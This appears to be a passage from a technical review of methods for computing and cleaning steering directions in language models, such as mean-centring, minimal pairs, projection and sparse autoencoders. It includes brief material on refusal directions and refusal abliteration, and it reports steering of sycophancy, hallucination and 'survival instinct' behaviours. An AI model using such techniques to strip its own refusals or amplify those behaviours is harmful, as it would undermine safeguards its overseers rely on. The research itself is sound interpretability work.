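A researcher with no natural negative set can subtract the average over ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues introduced this for steering in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They treat each activation as the sum of the desired feature, a large constant offset, and noise that averages to zero. The average over the positive set is then the feature plus the offset, and subtracting the average over a sample of training text leaves the feature.

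The offset can hide the concept completely. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and found the words that best matched each average. The top five were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After mean-centring, the fantasy average matched "enchanted" and the sports average matched "victorious". In GPT-J, mean-centring at one layer raised average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2% to 45.7%, but it did not help at every layer.

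The baseline in these comparisons subtracts nothing, so they show that the offset matters but do not test whether the context cancels. In the additive model, the noise assumption means every nuisance feature is as common in the positive set as in ordinary text. Suppose 90% of the positive examples are on a topic that makes up 20% of ordinary text. With the earlier concept vector (2, 0) and topic vector (0, 5), the contamination has length 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and the mean difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the concept.

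The broad average may include the positive examples themselves, as when Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average over their whole dataset. This changes only the vector's length. If a share s of the dataset shows the concept,

(positive average) − (overall average) = (1 − s) × (positive average − negative average)

so the direction is the same as with the remaining examples as the negative set.

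Subtracting an average over similar concepts gives more control than subtracting one over text in general. Xenos and colleagues found that subtracting the grand mean steered better than subtracting the mean of a single concept-free set in all three models they tested. Judging from their published gains, the improvement was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on AxBench's 2-point scale. One likely reason is that different models wrote AxBench's positive and concept-free examples. Subtracting the concept-free mean leaves the difference in style between those models in every direction, while the grand mean cancels most of it because it comes mostly from positive examples. A few comparison concepts may be enough. With their full method, which also filters the direction, 5 to 10 concepts gave most of the benefit, and 50 did slightly worse than 20.

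### Counterbalanced subtraction

In counterbalanced subtraction, the researcher chooses a second set or prompt to cancel something specific. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". This single pair was enough to steer a model, but using only one pair doesn't average out the peculiarities of the two words.

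*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a LessWrong post by ojorgensen (2023), compares two ways to isolate sports from the average activation over sports stories. That average contains components for sports, stories and the offset. Subtracting the average over stories of many kinds cancels the story component and the offset, leaving mostly sports. In GPT-2 XL, the best-matching words after mean-centring included "swirling" and "flames", which suit dramatic stories of any kind. After subtracting the average over stories in general, they included "scoreboard" and "spectators". This is one informal example, but the change is what the additive model predicts.

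"Love" minus "Hate" also cancels the offset, but the resulting vector contains the concept of hate, subtracted, as well as the concept of love. This does no harm if the model represents the two as opposite ends of one line. Otherwise, the vector pushes away from hate as well as towards love, and loses whatever the two have in common, such as strong emotion.

### Minimal pairs

In a minimal pair, the two examples differ only in the concept, often by a single word. Everything else cancels within the pair, however common it is in the data. The pairs should still differ from one another, because a concept's effect can depend on its context. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs a language model to write 25 such pairs and vary the sentence structure, profession and subject between them, so that the direction does not depend on one type of sentence.

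Pairing does not help with features that vary inside the pair. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, compute mean differences in the text encoder of an image generator, the part that turns a prompt into vectors. They show what happens when a language model writes pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man". The resulting age direction also changed the apparent gender of the person in the image. In the additive model, each such pair contributes

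(old − young) + (man − woman)

and more pairs of the same kind would only estimate this sum more precisely.

Ekin and Gandelsman reduced the problem by writing "a young person" and "an old person" and using only the activations at the words for age. The new direction changed age with much less effect on gender. They made both changes together and illustrate the result with one example, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Even with neutral wording, some of the gender difference will remain if the encoder itself links "old person" with men.

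The best evidence that minimal pairs can isolate a concept comes from directions that work in a different medium. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they built 100 text pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 image pairs. They made each image pair by editing one image into two opposite versions, asking the editing model to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same. Both versions contain traces of editing, which should largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing an edited image with the original would have left those traces in the direction. The researchers inspected every image pair and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%.

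Zeng and colleagues then added directions from text while the model generated images, and directions from images while it generated text. In the 8-billion-parameter model UniAR, the text directions had on average 84% of the image directions' steering effect on images, and the image directions had 74% of the text directions' effect on text. The wording of the text pairs has no counterpart in the images, and traces of image editing have none in the text, so neither could easily produce this transfer. Much of the useful part of each direction therefore probably represents the concept itself.

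As with other steering tests, this success does not prove that the directions are pure. In the other two models, directions from text steered images better than directions from images did, but mainly because the image directions worked poorly. Left versus right failed in almost every setting, so a minimal pair can control the context perfectly and still not give a direction that steers.

### Crossing the concept with each nuisance feature

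A crossed design includes every combination of the concept and the nuisance feature in equal numbers. If the nuisance feature is a topic, the four groups of texts have both the concept and the topic, only the concept, only the topic, or neither. The topic is then equally common in texts with and without the concept, so it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. In the experiments on evaluation awareness, Noël crossed two sets of framings and Devbunova crossed format with label.

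*C-ΔΘ* (2026) applies the design to refusal. It pairs each of 100 harmless requests with each of 100 refusals to form a positive set of 10,000 examples, and with each of 100 compliant replies to form a negative set of the same size. Every request appears 100 times in each set, so its topic, wording and length cancel. The usual refusal direction also contains harmfulness, but this one should contain little of it, because all the requests are harmless.

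A refusal and a compliant reply cannot be worded identically, so better-chosen examples cannot remove every difference between them. Averaging over 100 refusals dilutes the peculiarities of each one but keeps phrases that most of them use, such as apologies. The direction also reflects the model's state after a refusal has appeared in the text, which may differ from the state that leads it to refuse.

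The number of examples needed for crossing grows quickly with the number of nuisance features. Ten yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which needs examples with and without the concept. Like any balanced design, crossing also leaves the average interaction in the direction.

### Averaging within each topic

When the data already exist, a researcher can sort them into groups, called strata, that share a value of the nuisance feature. The researcher takes the mean difference within each stratum and then averages the differences. Consider the earlier example in which 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones are on the topic. The ordinary mean difference is (2, 4). Within each topic group, it is

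- on the topic: (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0)
- off the topic: (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0)

The average is (2, 0), which is the concept vector. Reweighting gives the same answer. Each on-topic positive example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each off-topic one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, with the weights reversed in the negative set.

This makes the direction noisier, because a few examples now get half of the weight. The table shows the expected cosine similarity with the concept vector, using the same noise as before.

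| Method | 100 examples per set | 10,000 examples per set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean difference, topic 90% / 10% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Average of within-topic differences, topic 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary mean difference, topic 50% / 50% | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Collecting balanced data is better than correcting unbalanced data, but the correction recovers most of the loss even with only ten examples in each minority group. It fails if the topic appears in every positive example and no negative one, because then neither the on-topic nor the off-topic examples include both positives and negatives. If the concept's effect differs between on-topic and off-topic examples, the correction gives an average of the two effects, with weights the researcher chooses.

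Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used this method to study directions for correct answers in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer by the same model, so the question cancels out of the mean difference. But a model is generally more likely to judge an answer correct when it is correct, so the mean difference also contains the model's judgement.

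To separate correctness from the model's own judgement of it, Lu asked each model whether its answer was right and looked at the cases where the model judged wrongly. A direction for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu computed directions on mathematics questions and tested them on film questions, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the ordinary mean difference tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order.

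Lu then computed the difference between correct and wrong answers separately among endorsed and rejected answers, and averaged the two differences. If the effects of correctness and the model's judgement add, this removes the effect of judgement from the direction. Yet the new direction ranked the conflicting answers in the wrong order in all eight tests, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.17 to 0.44. The corresponding direction for the model's judgement worked in every test, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93.

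If the model had no usable direction for correctness, the scores should have been near 0.5. Scores well below that suggest the directions for correctness and judgement overlap inside the model. Suppose correctness adds a vector of length 1, endorsement adds one of length 3, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Along the pure correctness direction, correctness raises an answer's score by 1, but endorsement raises it by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so endorsed wrong answers still score higher than correct answers that weren't endorsed. Even when balancing the data gives the right vector for a concept, that vector can therefore be a poor probe for it.

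### How the comparison words change a direction

A direction describes how the positive set differs from a particular negative set, so changing the negative set can change the direction even when the positive examples stay the same. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, show this with single words, using prompts in which a model has to guess a word from clues. For "bank" against "treasury", both prompts include "money" and "finance", but the "bank" prompt adds "teller" and "account" while the "treasury" prompt adds "bonds" and "reserve". When they compared the same target with five different words, the five directions had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

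Similarities well below 1 are expected. If words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, two directions for the same target from separate sets of k comparison words have a cosine similarity of k/(k + 1). This is 0.5 for one comparison word, 0.83 for five and 0.99 for 100. The measured values may be lower because the clues for the target also changed with the comparison word. In Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the five directions raised the steering score on sentences that already suggested the target from 1.28 to 1.46 out of 2, but raised the score on unrelated sentences only from 0.18 to 0.23.

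The same issue affects research on whether models can introspect, meaning report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Each vector was the activation for the prompt "Tell me about [word]" minus the average activation for other random words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Different comparison words might have produced different reports.

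The choice of comparison words should matter little if both sets come from the same pool. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses 50 comparison words, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses 99 with a different prompt, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 100. If the prompt were the same, sets of 50 and 100 words should give vectors with a similarity of about 0.99.

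The choice of comparison words can matter more than their number. If they are mostly concrete nouns, the vector for "justice" will contain the general difference between abstract and concrete words, however many comparison words there are. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at recognizing abstract nouns. With mostly concrete comparison words, vectors for abstract nouns would tend to be longer, which could make them easier to notice.

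If all the concepts differed from the comparison words in the same way, their vectors would share that difference and resemble one another, so measuring the vectors' similarity provides a partial check. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 500 concept vectors from Gemma 3 27B had an average cosine similarity of 0.032, so a component common to all of them could account for only about 3% of their squared length. But similarities between individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.28, about 20 times the value for random directions, so concepts within a category, such as abstract nouns, could still share a component.

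The choice of comparison words may affect whether the model can name an injected concept more than whether it notices the injection. When Lindsey reversed the vectors, the model reported injections about as often, but the words it named had no clear pattern. To test this directly, researchers could compute each vector with several pools of comparison words and check whether the model still names the same concept.

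### Can matching weaken a direction?

The main objection to these designs is that matching may remove useful signal or leave a vector too weak to use. Matching does remove signal if the matched feature is part of the concept. An anger direction computed from texts with identical vocabulary, for example, would lack whatever angry words contribute. Automatic matching has a similar risk, since the nearest-neighbour pairing in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* tends to select negative activations that already resemble the concept.

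In the 90%/10% example, matching shortens the vector from (2, 4) to (2, 0), but both vectors move an activation equally far along the concept. If the researcher scales them to the same length, the matched vector moves it more than twice as far. However, a short vector is harder to estimate from noisy examples. With the noise level used above, a concept vector of length 2 needs about 90 examples per set to reach an expected cosine similarity of 0.9, while one of length 0.5 needs about 1,400. Minimal pairs reduce the number needed, because much of the noise comes from the text itself and cancels within each pair.

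Petrov (2026) reports in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* that topic-matched refusal directions were ineffective in one 2-billion-parameter model. Results for other concepts suggest that better-chosen examples can help. In the planted-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, the direction from the natural mix of topics steered far better than the one from skewed data.

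Wang and colleagues also found that matched examples caused fewer side effects. They applied their matched clues to two behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B and compared the resulting vectors with those from standard multiple-choice pairs. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it showed the behaviour.

| Vector | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: harmless prompts | Honesty: misleading claims | Honesty: reasonable opinions |
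|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Matched clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The matched vectors had a stronger effect where the behaviour was appropriate and about half the score where it was not. Matching may not explain the whole improvement, because these vectors also average over three comparison words and use a different type of prompt. Matched clues worked less well for some words. "Bank" and "clinic" reached steering scores above 1.6, while "ambiguity" and "luck" stayed just below 1, and the matched clues for those two were less distinct in the model's activations. Close matching may leave too little difference between the clues for some abstract concepts, but in these experiments even the weakest matched vectors steered better than a simple difference between the words' input vectors.

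## Can a direction be cleaned after it has been computed?

Researchers can often remove much of the contamination from a finished direction if they can distinguish it from the concept. The simplest method is to subtract a nuisance feature they have already identified. They can also use neutral text, examples of other concepts, sparse autoencoder features, or directions for related concepts to identify what to remove. If the model's representations of the concept and the nuisance feature overlap, removing the nuisance feature also removes part of the concept.

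### Projecting out a known nuisance feature

Suppose a researcher suspects that a direction d contains a topic. The procedure has three steps:

1. Label some texts as on or off the topic, and compute the mean difference between the two groups.
2. Divide that vector by its length to get a vector u of length 1.
3. Subtract the component of d along u, which leaves d − (d · u)u.

In the earlier example with a concept vector of (2, 0) and topic frequencies of 90% and 10%, d is (2, 4). Projecting out the correct topic direction, (0, 1), leaves the concept vector, (2, 0). Xenos and colleagues used this procedure in the planted-topic experiment and recovered the whole loss in steering score.

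The topic direction is also a mean difference, so it can be contaminated in the same way. If the researcher computes it from the same examples, where 90% of the on-topic texts and 10% of the off-topic texts show the concept, the estimate is (0, 5) + 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 5). Projecting this out of (2, 4) leaves about (0.65, −0.21). The cosine similarity with the concept vector rises from 0.45 to 0.95, but the result is about a third as long as the concept vector, which makes it more sensitive to noise. When the topic appears in every positive example and no negative one, the topic estimate is identical to d, and projecting it out gives the zero vector.

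A researcher can avoid this by estimating the nuisance direction from examples that all have the same concept label. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, did this for classifiers that relied on misleading cues, such as the background in photographs of birds. Within one class of bird, they subtracted the average activation for the rarer background from the average for the more common one, which cancelled out the contribution of the class. They then projected this difference out of the activations while the classifier ran. Their best variant raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background from 62% to 84%. Accuracy rose from 48% to 65% in a similar test on hair colour, where gender was the misleading cue. A method that trains the classifier to do well on its worst group reached 91% and 89%, so projection removed only part of the problem.

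LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits the activations instead of a finished direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE as removing all covariance between the activations and a label while changing the activations as little as possible. If the label marks whether a text is on-topic, this makes the on-topic and off-topic averages identical, so no linear classifier can detect the topic. But if the concept is more common in on-topic texts, part of the difference between those averages comes from the concept, and LEACE removes that part too.

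*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that LEACE does not account for the model's main task. It proposes an extension called SPLICE, which also requires the activations to keep their covariance with a second label, such as the concept. This may help a classifier, but it cannot clean a mean difference, because for a yes-or-no concept that covariance is proportional to the mean difference. SPLICE would therefore leave the mean difference unchanged, including the contamination.

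### What projection can cost

Projection removes too much when the concept vector has a component along the nuisance direction. Suppose the concept vector is (1.6, 1.2), which also has length 2, and the topic vector is still (0, 5). Projecting out the topic leaves (1.6, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the concept vector. This result is the same whatever the topic frequencies were, so projection improves the computed direction only if its similarity to the concept vector was below 0.8 beforehand, and can otherwise make it worse.

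| Topic frequency (positive / negative) | Mean difference | Cosine with concept before | Cosine after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 60% / 40% | (1.6, 2.2) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 90% / 10% | (1.6, 5.2) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10% / 90% | (1.6, −2.8) | −0.12 | 0.80 |

With balanced or mildly unbalanced data, projection makes the direction worse. At 90% and 10%, the original direction moves activations too far along the topic axis, and the cleaned one moves them too little by about the same amount. Projection helps most in the last row, where the contamination outweighs the concept's own component along the topic axis and reverses its sign.

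The cleaned direction may still be the better probe. If the probe's weights are the true concept vector, the concept raises a text's score by 4 and the topic raises it by 1.2 × 5 = 6. If the weights are the cleaned direction, (1.6, 0), the concept raises the score by 2.56 and the topic has no effect. A researcher who wants to detect the concept might accept a loss that would matter for steering.

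Computing the mean difference within each topic and then averaging the results would give (1.6, 1.2), so this is the better choice when the training examples have topic labels and the topic does not coincide completely with the concept. If they do coincide completely, a researcher can still project out a topic direction estimated from other texts.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule. If the concept and the nuisance feature have a cosine similarity of ρ, projection keeps √(1 − ρ²) of the concept vector's length. That is 80% when ρ is 0.6, as in the example, but only 31% when ρ is 0.95. A slanted projection can remove the nuisance feature and leave the concept intact, but it must lengthen some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and 3.2 when ρ is 0.95. In the example, it would turn every vector (x, y) into (x, 0.75x), so (1.6, 5.2)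 would become (1.6, 1.2). However, constructing this projection requires the true concept vector, which the researcher is trying to find.

Gupta and colleagues may have seen this problem in a test on photographs of faces, where the classifier had to identify gender and age was the misleading cue. Removing one carefully chosen direction raised the worst group's accuracy from 74% to 80%. Removing a separate direction at every layer and position lowered that group's accuracy to 51% or less and also reduced average accuracy. The age directions at some layers may also have carried information about gender.

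### Removing what varies in neutral text

When the nuisance features are unknown, a researcher can remove the directions along which ordinary text varies most. Anthropic researchers used this method in 2026 to clean vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and others have since repeated it on open models. The researcher collects activations on emotionally neutral texts and computes their principal components, which are perpendicular directions of length 1 in order of how much the activations vary along them. The researcher keeps the first K components, p₁ to p_K, that together account for 50% of the variance, and projects all of them out of each emotion vector d:

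cleaned vector = d − (d · p₁)p₁ − … − (d · p_K)p_K

The method needs no labels for nuisance features. It assumes that the emotions lie mostly outside the removed directions and that nuisance features vary enough in neutral text to appear among the main components.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the method to Gemma-2-27B before any chat training. Claude wrote 12 stories for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each emotion's stories, from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the grand mean. Because every emotion had the same topics in equal numbers, this subtraction should already have cancelled the effect of topic. Hollowell then projected out the main components of Gemma's activations on 500 neutral dialogues about the same topics, which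 removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors. The removed variance could include differences in style between stories about different emotions, but also some emotional content.

To compare the vectors with human judgements, Hollowell took the two main directions along which the emotion vectors vary. One should correspond to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the other to arousal (how excited or calm it is). The table gives the correlations between these directions and human ratings of 45 emotions, both at layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and for the word vectors that enter the first layer.

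| Measure | Raw vectors | Cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Valence, input word vectors | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Arousal, input word vectors | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, cleaning slightly improved the correlations with valence and arousal, but the main structure was already clear before cleaning. The gains are small compared with the uncertainty: with only 45 emotions, the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. In the input word vectors, cleaning weakened the correlation with arousal, possibly because neutral texts also vary in features related to arousal.

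Hollowell ran the cleaned vectors over 47,274 other documents and found that about half had their highest score on a number, punctuation mark, space or function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, about two-thirds of the time. Among 148 high-scoring documents that contained the emotion's name, the highest score fell on that name only nine times, but the passages around the vectors' peaks usually suited the emotion. A full stop's activation can summarize the sentence before it, so a peak there is not necessarily contamination.

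Cleaned vectors still depend on the stories used to compute them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Each model wrote one collection of stories, and the researchers tested both models on both collections. After cleaning, the best correlations with arousal were 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories but only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's. Correlations with valence ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across all cases. The Apertus stories may have conveyed less information about arousal, which cleaning could not restore.

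*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in three models that read both text and images. The researchers computed vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and generated images, and used neutral examples to clean the vectors. Even after cleaning, the choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model. On a scale where 1 means that the emotions have the same relationships to one another, the median similarity was 0.99 between different models with the same source, and 0.90 between different sources in the same model. For example, disgust was closer to happiness in the vectors from one collection of photographs, but more often closer to anger in those from the other sources.

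### Using other concepts to identify nuisance variation

Contrastive covariance, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, keeps directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. For each concept, compute the matrix S, which is the average of hhᵀ over its centred activations h. For any direction w of length 1, wᵀSw is the average squared projection of the concept's examples onto w.
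3. Compute A = S for the target concept − r × (average S for the other concepts).
4. Keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score for the target minus r times the average score for the other concepts.
5. Project the target's mean difference from the grand mean onto these k directions, and discard the rest.

Step 2 counts both the spread of a concept's examples and the distance of their average from the grand mean. A topic that appears in some examples of many concepts therefore increases the second term in A, and the method tends to discard the topic without needing topic labels.

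The result depends heavily on the penalty weight r. In the example with concept vector (2, 0) and topic vector (0, 5), suppose that 90% of the target's texts and 10% of every other concept's texts are on the topic, that there are many other concepts, and that noise has a variance of 1 along each axis. The mean difference is again (2, 4). If the researcher keeps one eigenvector, r = 1 gives a cosine similarity with the concept vector of 0.45, which is no better than the mean difference. The similarity rises to 0.85 with r = 10 and to above 0.99 with r = 100. A larger penalty helps here because the other concepts' texts vary more along the topic axis than along the concept axis. If none of their texts were on the topic, no value of r would remove the topic component.

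Xenos and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores range from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100. The default settings are k = 32 and r = 1, and the tuned version uses values of k and r tuned for each concept.

| Benchmark | Mean difference | Contrastive covariance, default | Contrastive covariance, tuned | Prompting |
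|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Truthful answers | 84.8 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| Personality traits | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions | 78.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

The tuned version beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The default version did so in ten, so tuning does not explain most of the advantage. Prompting was still better on AxBench in all three models but worse on the other benchmarks. In a study on AxBench, 23 human raters preferred the method in 58% to 67% of comparisons with each alternative, mostly because the concept was more evident. It did somewhat worse on fluency and relevance.

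Steering with the cleaned direction also lasted longer. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80%. With the ordinary mean difference, it fell from 36% to 10%, mainly because the model began to repeat itself.

Both the grand mean and the projection contribute to the method's gains. When Xenos and colleagues applied only the projection to the ordinary mean difference, AxBench scores rose by 0.28 to 0.36. The projection added 0.17 to 0.19 when they applied it to the difference from the grand mean. But keeping only a few dozen of several thousand directions also discards most random noise, so these gains don't show how much contamination the method removed. The planted-topic experiment is better evidence of that.

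In one of their examples, the projection does seem to remove unwanted content. For the concept of programming with dates, the words that best matched the ordinary mean difference in Qwen were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After the projection, the best matches were pieces of code for handling dates and times.

The method could also remove part of the target when the other concepts resemble it. If the comparison set for joy included happiness and delight, it would penalize directions that all three share. The method also needs enough examples of each concept to estimate the matrices, as Xenos and colleagues acknowledge.

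### Splitting a direction into features

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction. If some features correspond to the concept and others to its context, a researcher can rebuild the mean-difference direction from the concept features alone. The result depends on how the researcher decides which features those are.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose the autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the positive and negative sets. They set all other features to zero, rebuilt each activation, and computed the mean difference from the rebuilt activations. They also added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder could not represent, so any contamination in that part remained.

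This rule can remove random noise, but it is poorly suited to removing contamination. A topic that appears in 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones will rank among the features that differ most, so the rule will keep it.

The steering results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each, and measured how much steering raised the share of answers that showed the intended behaviour. The ordinary mean difference raised it by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Denoised vectors that kept 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 features raised it by 23.3, 21.7, 19.0 and 23.0 points. For refusal, every denoised vector did slightly worse than the original. With 50 prompts, a single answer changes a score by two points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

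Selecting features by meaning avoids this problem in principle. In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a written description of each feature that was stronger in the positive set and asked whether the feature was relevant to the behaviour. They combined the irrelevant features into one vector and subtracted it from the mean difference. They also searched the autoencoder for relevant features that the training examples had missed, and added those.

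With 50 training pairs per behaviour, the language model labelled more than 93% of the features irrelevant. This percentage counts features without weighting them by their contribution to the vector's length, so it does not mean 93% of the direction was contamination. The table shows the percentage of 50 open-ended answers from Llama-3-8B that displayed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Mean difference | Refined vector |
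|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| Accepting correction | 88% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 78% | 88% |

The refined vector did better for every behaviour, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Some of this improvement probably comes from the added features and from tuning each part's strength separately for each behaviour. The method also depends on accurate feature descriptions, because a language model may reject a relevant feature if its description is unhelpful.

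Both methods need a large autoencoder already trained on the model. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead trains a small one, with only 16 features, on the differences between paired positive and negative activations. The researchers steer a model with each feature separately, ask a language model to describe what changed, and keep the features whose descriptions are relevant, accurate and distinct. For example, they split a direction for medical text in one Qwen model into cell biology, treatments, research findings and diseases.

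The researchers tested whether the separate features were more specific than the mean difference by comparing descriptions of what each vector added to answers on different subjects. A vector with one consistent effect should produce similar descriptions. The average similarity was higher for the separate features in seven of eight tests, typically around 0.4 compared with 0.2 for the mean difference. Part of this improvement came from filtering the features, since the same filter also made the effects of randomly chosen pair differences more consistent.

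The method can reveal unexpected components. For example, a direction for unsafe answers also contained features for declining requests, possibly because the positive examples involved harmful requests. Projecting out such a feature clearly changed the models' behaviour when the researchers steered at a middle layer, but had little effect at a later one. So even a feature with a sensible description can matter much less at some layers than at others.

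### Correcting several directions together

A researcher who has directions for several concepts can adjust them jointly, so that steering towards one produces no movement along the others. The method that Pan and colleagues used for human values starts with the overlap matrix G, which contains the cosine similarity between every pair of directions after each has been scaled to length 1. Let w list the movement that the researcher wants along each direction. The steering vector is then a weighted sum of the directions, with weights

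α = G⁻¹w

The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so steering by one unit along the first also moves the activation 0.6 along the second. The inverse of their cosine similarity matrix gives weights of 1.5625 and −0.9375, and the weighted sum of the two directions is (1.25, 0). Adding this vector moves the activation by 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second.

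With two directions, this is ordinary projection followed by rescaling, so it has the same drawback. If (0.8, 0.6) was the true concept direction, the corrected vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with it and must be 25% longer to produce the same movement along the concept. With four directions whose pairwise cosine similarities are all 0.69, the corrected vector is 58% longer and has a similarity of 0.63 with the original.

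The method can remove a nuisance feature that all the directions share, such as the effect of a persona in the prompt. Suppose four concepts have perpendicular vectors of length 2, and each mean difference also contains the same nuisance vector of length 3. The table shows the cosine similarities of one mean difference before and after the correction.

| Cosine similarity with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
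| Its own concept | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The shared nuisance feature | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Each of the other concepts | 0 | −0.26 |

The correction removes most of the nuisance feature but also makes the vector point away from the other concepts, because the vector becomes perpendicular to the contaminated directions rather than to the concepts themselves. This may explain why Pan and colleagues' correction reduced the emphasis on the other values.

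The net effect of the corrected vectors averaged 14.0% but varied widely between values. It was 23.2% for social justice but only 2.7% for duties to future generations, where the steered answers emphasized the target slightly less often than the unsteered ones. When Pan and colleagues corrected directions from principal components, the net effect for social justice was −5.4%. They conclude that the correction cannot create a signal that the original direction lacks.

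The correction still helped with eight and ten values. Uncorrected steering had a net effect of about −3.5%, meaning the other values rose more than the target, while corrected steering had net effects of 9.0% and 6.7%. In the main four-value test, asking the model to emphasize a value had a net effect of 16.9%, which was not significantly different from corrected steering. Together, the request and corrected steering had a net effect of 27.7%.

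### Which labels each method needs

Every method relies on some information beyond the original direction, and this determines which nuisance features it can miss.

| Method | What the researcher must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or LEACE | Labels for the nuisance feature | Any feature without labels |
| Neutral components | Neutral texts, without labels | Features that vary little in neutral text |
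| Contrastive covariance | Labelled examples of several concepts | Features found only in the target's examples |
| Autoencoder, largest differences | The original two sets and an autoencoder | Any feature with a large frequency gap |
| Autoencoder, by meaning | An autoencoder and feature descriptions | Features with wrong descriptions or no clear feature of their own |
| Overlap matrix | Directions for all the concepts to protect | Anything outside those directions |

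Labels for the nuisance feature give the most control but help only if the researcher already suspects that feature. In the planted-topic experiment, contrastive covariance did almost as well as the projection that used the true topic direction, so a researcher with examples of many concepts may lose little without topic labels. A researcher with only two sets of examples may have no practical option except neutral text or an autoencoder.

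None of these methods can determine whether a feature belongs to the concept. If angry texts contain more insults than calm ones, a researcher has to judge whether insults are context or part of anger. In the meaning-based method, a language model makes that judgement. The 50% threshold for neutral components determines the answer indirectly, without reference to the concept.

### Why clean geometry does not guarantee clean behaviour

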